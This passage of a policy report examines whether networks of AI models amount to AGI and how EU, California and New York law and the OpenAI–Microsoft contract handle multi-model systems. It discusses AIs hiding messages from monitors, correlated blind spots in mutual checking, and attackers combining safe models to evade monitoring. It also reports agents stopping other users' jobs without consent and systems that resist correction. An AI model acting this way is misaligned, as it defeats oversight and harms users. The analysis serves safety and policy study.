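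The shift to broad models weakens one of Drexler's main safeguards. He wanted different systems to check one another, and he stressed that this works only if they are diverse. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If both come from the same base model and make the same mistakes, 10% will still get through. Developers now make many specialised products by adapting a few base models, so these products are less likely to make independent mistakes than services that different teams trained from scratch.

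### Collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularise the worry about a single powerful agent, but it also describes a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller intellects. Their combined performance would far exceed that of any existing system across many very general fields. Companies and scientific communities are weaker examples of such collectives. Bostrom thought that increasingly close integration might eventually turn a collective superintelligence into a single mind.

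In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo applies this idea to AI and separates it from two similar ones:

| | One AGI with modules | Drexler's services | Collective AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each part generally intelligent? | No | No | Yes |
| How do the parts learn? | Together, towards one objective | On different tasks | Individually, and they may begin as copies |
| Why do they cooperate? | Training fits them together | Developers connect them | It suits each member |
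| Might a part have large-scale goals? | No | No | Yes |

None of the four example systems is a collective AGI, because all their components are narrow. A country of researchers would be closer to one. Ngo observes that, from a chimpanzee's point of view, no single human was intelligent enough to take over the world. Millions of humans became powerful by building on one another's knowledge.

He compares a collective with a single AGI that can do equally good intellectual work, and finds reasons to prefer each. Members of a collective may have to exchange messages in a standard language, which people could monitor. A reader replied that if bandwidth were limited, the AIs would compress their messages until the messages looked like random noise. A collective is easier to reorganise than a single network, but may be harder to retrain. When twenty agents fail together, the developers may not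 know which one's behaviour to correct. An agent that tries something new may also disrupt the others and learn not to try again.

Members with different goals might work against each other, which would make the collective less of an agent. Competition between them could also lead the whole group to behave harmfully, as competition between companies can. Ngo concludes that the danger depends mainly on how the members learn, and that it is unclear whether a collective or a single system is safer when both are trained in the same way. His comparison is a reason not to assume that a design is safer just because it uses many systems.

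### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., December 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns about the kind of system Drexler describes. It proposes the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which is that AGI-level ability may first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which is an AGI.

Their main reason is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. If a leading model cost a dollar per invoice and a specialist cost two cents, a company with a million invoices would save $980,000 by using the specialist. Such savings create demand for many different agents and for software that finds the right one. Developers also add tools and instructions that make an agent better in one field and sometimes worse in others. Common communication standards then let these agents find and hire one another.

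Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the result with a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The group can produce an analysis that none of its members could. The example is realistic, since Kim and colleagues found that teams gained most on financial analysis. But it covers only one kind of report, which is far from the breadth of human ability. An agent can also fall short of AGI without being narrow, and a program that can find and interpret market news is probably a broad language model. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to think that narrow components alone could become general.

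The word "first" in the hypothesis also looks less justified than it did. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no individual model had come close to the full range of human abilities. Less than a year later, OpenAI suggested that a single model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the start of AGI.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that general intelligence could emerge from a network of agents without anyone recognizing it, whether or not a single general model comes first. A company can test a model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network that grows out of many companies' agents. Its abilities might grow slowly or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely do things no member can do alone, over a wide enough range of tasks, and for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. This would be difficult because each company sees only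 its own agents' part of the work.

A patchwork AGI might also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its AI agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as a physical repair.

As safeguards, they propose controlled markets for agents, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and regulation.

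### Safety in teams of agents

Companies mostly test the behaviour of one model at a time, so it matters whether a team of well-behaved agents also behaves well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In each team, a manager divided a software project among eight coders, who could not talk to one another.

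One project was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost

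(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to decide which goal mattered more. In a second project, a news recommender, the competing goals were getting more views and limiting misinformation. The table gives the difference between the team's safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points. For the first project, the safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the recommender it was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

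| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other, so a team's good result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another.

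Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team were less likely to test the finished program, and those who noticed that it would miss sick patients were less likely to fix it if the fault lay outside their own part. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to how each program had turned out. In the news project, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

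Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This is direct evidence against relying on checks between copies of one model. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. In the sepsis project, teams with both scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams. The study tested only Claude models, typically with about 30 runs per comparison.

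The agents in that study shared a project, whereas Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user to serve. They built 77 scenarios in which users competed for something limited, such as computing time or a doctor's appointments, and compared a team with one coordinator that acted for everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could communicate:

| Setting | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team |
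|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release with a deadline | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. Many agents in the larger computing teams did nothing. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

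Such teams have trouble coordinating on a shared calendar, which makes them seem unlikely to take over the world, but this weakness may be easy to fix. With three extra instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from other callers, the Opus 5 clinic teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3% over all the clinic scenarios, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. Better coordination would help a team pursue a harmful goal as much as it would help a team serve its users.

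All the agents in both studies were broad models that could have detected a problem outside their own job. In the orchestrated system, the structure predictor could not detect that its result was about to harm someone. Whoever builds a system from narrow components therefore has to make the planner or a person responsible for the whole system's safety.

### Dangers that need no general intelligence

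Some of the worst outcomes don't require AGI under any definition. Hendrycks and colleagues define five kinds of AI, separately from AGI, that would be important in their own right. The last column is a rough judgement of how broad each would have to be.

| Kind of AI | What it can do | Breadth it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Biology and laboratory work |
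| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, financial systems or defence networks | Computing and planning |
| Self-sustaining AI | Run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | Little if nobody opposes it, much more if people do |
| Recursive AI | Carry out all of AI research and development without human input | Every skill used in AI research |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones | More than Hendrycks and colleagues require of AGI |

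A system of the first kind could kill millions of people and still be unable to follow a joke or plan a holiday. Computer worms already copy themselves and survive attempts to remove them without understanding anything, although they cannot invent new defences. Because an AI can threaten national security even if it cannot fold clothes or drive a car, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments base their decisions on particular dangerous abilities, not on whether a system has crossed an unclear line called AGI.

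Combining systems can add to these dangers even if each system seems safe. Srinivasan and colleagues cite work by Erik Jones and others, who found that an attacker could combine individually safe models to do harmful tasks that none could reliably do alone. Such a combination is also a system built from separate components. Drexler's idea of monitoring which services a task uses would help only if one monitor covered all of them. An attacker who used services from several companies might never trigger an alarm at any of them.

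### Which arguments survive each answer?

Refusing to call a network of programs generally intelligent doesn't change what the network can do. An answer to the main question is a reason to expect less risk only if it is a claim about ability, such as the claim that narrow components could never cover the tasks involved in a takeover. The table compares three answers.

| Risk argument | If broad performance is enough | If the system must also learn new skills | If only a single system can be general |
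|---|---|---|---|
| People misuse a dangerous specialist ability | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| AI speeds up AI research beyond human control | Survives | Survives | Survives, because separate research programs could do it |
| AGI emerges in a network and nobody notices | Survives | Survives if the network can build or train new parts | Fails as a claim about AGI, but the network could be just as dangerous |
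| A general system resists correction | Survives only if its parts serve a long-range goal | Survives only if its parts serve a long-range goal | Survives only if the system has a long-range goal |

In every column, the argument about resistance needs the extra premise that the system pursues a long-term goal, because a single general system might only answer questions, while an ensemble might pursue one aim for years. Drexler's model is safest if every part has a limited task, including the part that assigns the work. If a broad planner had a long-term goal and controlled the other programs, the argument about a single dangerous agent would apply to the planner, however narrow they were.

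## How do laws and contracts treat systems made of many models?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not rely on the term AGI, so applying them doesn't require a definition of general intelligence. They mostly regulate models, and they identify the most powerful ones by training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it fairly easily for one model, but an ensemble has no single training run to measure.

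### General-purpose AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is "based on a general-purpose AI model" and can serve a variety of purposes.

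That last condition excludes any ensemble whose components are all narrow. If the routed system grew from twenty programs to ten thousand and could do most office work, it would serve a variety of purposes. It still would not be a general-purpose AI system under the Act, because it would contain no general-purpose model.

*Recital 100* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory notes that accompany the EU AI Act, counts a system as general-purpose when building in a general-purpose model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. The drafters evidently assumed that a system gets its generality from a model. That assumption fits current products such as GPT-5 and Perplexity's Computer, whose breadth comes from the models inside them.

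A regulator would find it hard to close the gap by arguing that a whole ensemble is one model. Article 3 leaves room for the argument because it never defines "AI model" on its own, but the Act treats models as components that become systems when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. A planner that directs twenty trained programs looks much more like a system. The European Commission applies the same scheme to AI agents. It considers the existing definitions sufficient because an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system.

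Companies that offer general-purpose models must document them, inform the firms that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can add a model below that threshold after considering factors such as how many tasks it can do without further training and which tools it can use. European law therefore takes some account of the system around a model, but only if the model itself is general-purpose.

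The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a much lower marker for deciding that. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For a typical language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The billion is no accident. The European Commission quotes another of the Act's explanatory notes, which treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general.

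Compute is only a stand-in for breadth, and evidence about breadth can override it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists models for transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as examples outside the definition if they lack broad abilities, even when they are above the marker. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model below the marker can still count if it is broad enough, and that the draft guidelines had set the marker ten times lower.

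The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems. The amendment appears not to have changed how the Act treats general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* gives the same definition of an AI system as before. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which includes guidance published as late as July 2026, still lists the 2025 guidelines.

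### Frontier models in California and New York

California's law, usually known as SB 53, builds up its main definition in stages. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text, gives them as follows:

- An artificial intelligence model is "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs.
- A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model with a broad set of training data and a design meant for general output, which people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.
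- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer.

Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If a developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

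The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a different test. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, if their own training cost more than $5 million. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing.

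New York then brought its law much closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, revenue replaced computing costs in the test for large developers. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

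### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have also proposed three sets of federal rules, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced AI and could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | How it would control models | Who would test them |
|---|---|---|
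| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company can release an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards that models must meet | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

All three require testing of the model and make its developer responsible for complying. The July version of FRONTIER, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, also varied the duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Politicians do not always distinguish models from systems. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs refers to frontier models, while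 her co-sponsor Celeste Maloy refers to "the most powerful AI systems". The two terms cover the same things for most of today's products, but they may not for an ensemble.

Two parts of the SAFE AI draft might apply to ensembles anyway. One would let the regulator require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or what goes into developing them. If the regulator limited a company's total compute, the limit would apply to twenty models as much as to one, although the provision refers to frontier models. The other would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This wouldn't require a compute threshold for the whole system, but someone would have to work out whose model acted. If a translator drops part of a protein sequence and the next company's program acts on the damaged text, each developer can blame the other.

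### Twenty models below every threshold

Suppose a company trains twenty specialist models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, which is roughly what a model with 100 billion parameters would need for 10 trillion tokens. Together they use

20 × 6 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The models' combined training compute is twelve times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 20% above California's threshold. But each model alone reaches only 60% of the EU threshold and 6% of the Californian one.

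In Europe, the result depends on the kind of specialist models involved. A model that only predicts protein structures is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used. But many companies make specialists by adapting a broad language model, and a model adapted for legal work may still be able to write poems and explain chemistry. At 60 times the Commission's compute marker, such a model would almost certainly count as general-purpose.

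| Law | Maker of twenty narrow models | Maker of twenty broad models, each adapted to one field | Another firm that joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duties for general-purpose models | Basic duties for each model, with no presumption of systemic risk | Duties for AI systems, depending on the system's use |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | None | None |

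In Europe, a company that both makes broad models and combines them has two sets of duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company normally puts a model on the market when it builds that model into its own product. If a different firm combines the models, their maker keeps the duties for models unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. These rules do not make twenty combined models count as one model with systemic risk.

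California's law probably doesn't treat the joined product as one model, though its wording leaves more room for argument because it defines a model as a kind of system. A lawyer could say that the product is an "artificial intelligence model" trained on a broad set of data and designed for generality, so all 1.2 × 10^26 operations count. But the rule for counting compute refers to "the original training run" and later changes to a preceding foundation model, which would be an odd way to describe twenty separate runs. The law also distinguishes a model from the software around it when it refers to combining a frontier model with "other software".

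Even if a court accepted the broad reading, it would cover a combined system only when the same company trained the models and joined them. A frontier developer must have trained a frontier model or started to train one. If one company trains the twenty models and sells them to another, which joins them, the combined system would make neither company a frontier developer, because the first didn't build the system and the second didn't train anything.

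So none of these laws adds up compute across separate components. New York's original version came closest. It added up a developer's computing costs, but only if the developer already had a frontier model. The company in the example has none, so that version wouldn't have covered it either.

The result could change if engineers merged the specialists into a single network, as the FlexOlmo researchers did. The EU's threshold refers to the cumulative compute behind a model, so the company would have little reason to leave out the compute used to train the specialists. A merged model with broad abilities would then be presumed risky in the EU and would probably count as a frontier model in California. A system that orchestrated the same twenty specialists without merging them might be just as capable and remain outside both rules.

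### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contracts

These laws avoid the term AGI, but a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI worth many billions of dollars once depended on it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 in return for rights to its technology, excluding AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

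Under this test, twenty narrow programs could qualify as easily as one model. A program that designed extremely profitable drugs might pass even if it could do nothing else. A system that could do any human job might fail if competition had pushed prices close to costs. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on markets as well as on what a system can do.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that confirmation or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 and now included models developed after AGI.

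The panel would have had to choose between definitions that differ on whether ensembles count, so experts could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about the verdict. OpenAI's charter allows for many programs working together. Microsoft, which stood to lose revenue, would have had reason to prefer a stricter definition, such as one with the unity clause in the Metaculus question.

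The companies removed this problem in April 2026 by replacing the trigger with fixed terms. OpenAI would share revenue until 2030, up to a cap and regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products until 2032. So when OpenAI suggested in September that GPT-6 Astra marked the start of AGI, the payments did not depend on whether that claim was right.

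Fixed dates work well for dividing revenue because both sides can check them without dispute. Lawmakers can't use them to decide when an AI system needs safety tests, so they have to find something about the AI or its developer to measure.

### Adding up a system's compute

The most direct way to cover the twenty models would be to apply the threshold to the whole system. This would remove the legal difference between a merged network and an ensemble with the same training compute, and it would take little work when one company has all the records.

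But the sum can be misleading. Suppose a company trains one base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and adapts twenty copies of it to different fields, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP for each. If a regulator adds up the full training history of every copy, the total is

20 × (5 × 10^24 + 5 × 10^22) = 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP

which is above the Californian threshold. If the regulator counts the shared base model once, it is

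5 × 10^24 + 20 × 5 × 10^22 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

A sensible rule for adding up a system's training compute would count training shared by several components only once, because that total is the compute the company actually used. Applying the rule requires a record of where each component came from, which a firm that rents models from several suppliers may not have.

Total compute is also a poor measure of what the parts can do together. Twenty weather models could together exceed the threshold and still only be able to forecast the weather. Training compute also leaves out the software around a model, called its harness, even though Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness and no further training.

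The rule would also need to define what counts as one system. It seems excessive to regulate a shop that sells access to twenty models through one website as if it had built a powerful AI. But if such collections are exempt, a company could sell the parts separately and leave its customers to connect them. The extensible system causes a different problem, because it keeps training components after the company sells it. Its total might cross the threshold while a customer is using it, with no new release to alert anyone.

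### Testing what the system can do

A regulator could instead test whether a complete system can do specific dangerous things, such as helping someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. This would treat single models and ensembles alike. It would also avoid burdening twenty harmless weather models, and it could catch a small system that had gained a dangerous ability with little compute.

Testing a whole system costs much more because experts have to design and run the tests. Some results may be out of date as soon as a developer replaces a component or gives the planner a new tool. Nobody could test every combination of components. Testers could concentrate on combinations that seem relevant to a particular danger, but they might miss one that nobody expected. A developer could also make a system look safer by testing it with less time, fewer tools or a weaker harness than customers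 will have.

Companies would also find it harder to plan, because they would not know which rules applied until they had built something to test. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favour a compute threshold for each model over tests of ability. They also count against adding up components, since a company that trains a specialist model may not know what someone will later connect to it.

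### Regulating the developer

Rules could also apply to companies above a certain size, measured by revenue or by the total compute they use for AI development. A company with twenty models would then have the same duties as a company with one large model, and a regulator would not have to decide where one system ends and another begins. Revenue appears in company accounts, so a revenue test is easy to apply and outsiders can often check it.

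The California and New York laws follow this approach only partly. Revenue determines how many duties a frontier developer has, but a company becomes a frontier developer only by training a frontier model. The company in the example could earn $10 billion a year and still have no duties under either law.

A true size test would cover that company, but it would also burden rich companies with harmless products and miss small ones with dangerous products. A small firm can rent twenty powerful models and connect them without training anything. The obvious way for a company to avoid such a test is to split up. SB 53 guards against this by counting the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), but independent firms that trade with one another are not affiliates. A size test would therefore do little about patchwork AGI, in which the ability belongs to a network with many owners.

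### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a test based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are strong in all three. A protein-structure program is highly intelligent in its field but narrow and passive, while a self-driving car acts by itself but does only one job. The requirements would increase with the number of properties in which a system is strong. A system strong in all three would need approval of a safety plan before training, and its developers would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Aguirre would also prohibit, for now, any AI that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second.

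The three properties belong to the whole system, so Aguirre's test can apply to an ensemble that contains no general-purpose model. The test also gives companies a reason to leave out a property their product doesn't need. The orchestrated system would face moderate requirements at most, because it acts with some autonomy and is very good at a few tasks but is far from general. The extensible system might start in the same group but leave that group as it learned more, so someone would have to reassess it regularly.

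The compute cap, by contrast, would have little effect on the example. Even if a regulator added up the compute of all the models, it would take 167 of them to exceed 10^27 FLOP.

The test's main weakness is that there are no agreed measures of the three properties. Measuring generality raises the same disagreements that divide Chollet, Legg and Hutter, and others, but here the result could determine legal penalties. Autonomy is slightly easier to observe, but a customer can add it by writing a short program that keeps giving a model its next instruction. A company could also sell a general adviser and a narrow program that carries out plans, each strong in only two properties, and let customers combine them. And an AI that designs pathogens may be dangerous without being general or autonomous, so it would need strict rules of its own. Aguirre's scheme allows for requirements based on risk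 in such cases, but those requirements would depend on a test for dangerous abilities instead of the three properties.

A law could combine these measures. Developer size and total compute are easy enough to check that they could serve as a first filter, and tests of the assembled system could then decide which duties apply. For ensembles, the most important change would be to make the firm that joins the components responsible for testing the result, even if it trained none of them. That firm is the only party that can see how all the parts work together, and it couldn't avoid the duty by buying smaller models. This rule wouldn't cover networks that nobody assembled, where independent agents find and hire one another. The closest thing to a responsible party there may be the marketplace that connects the agents, much as a stock exchange has to watch for trading patterns that no single trader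 can see.
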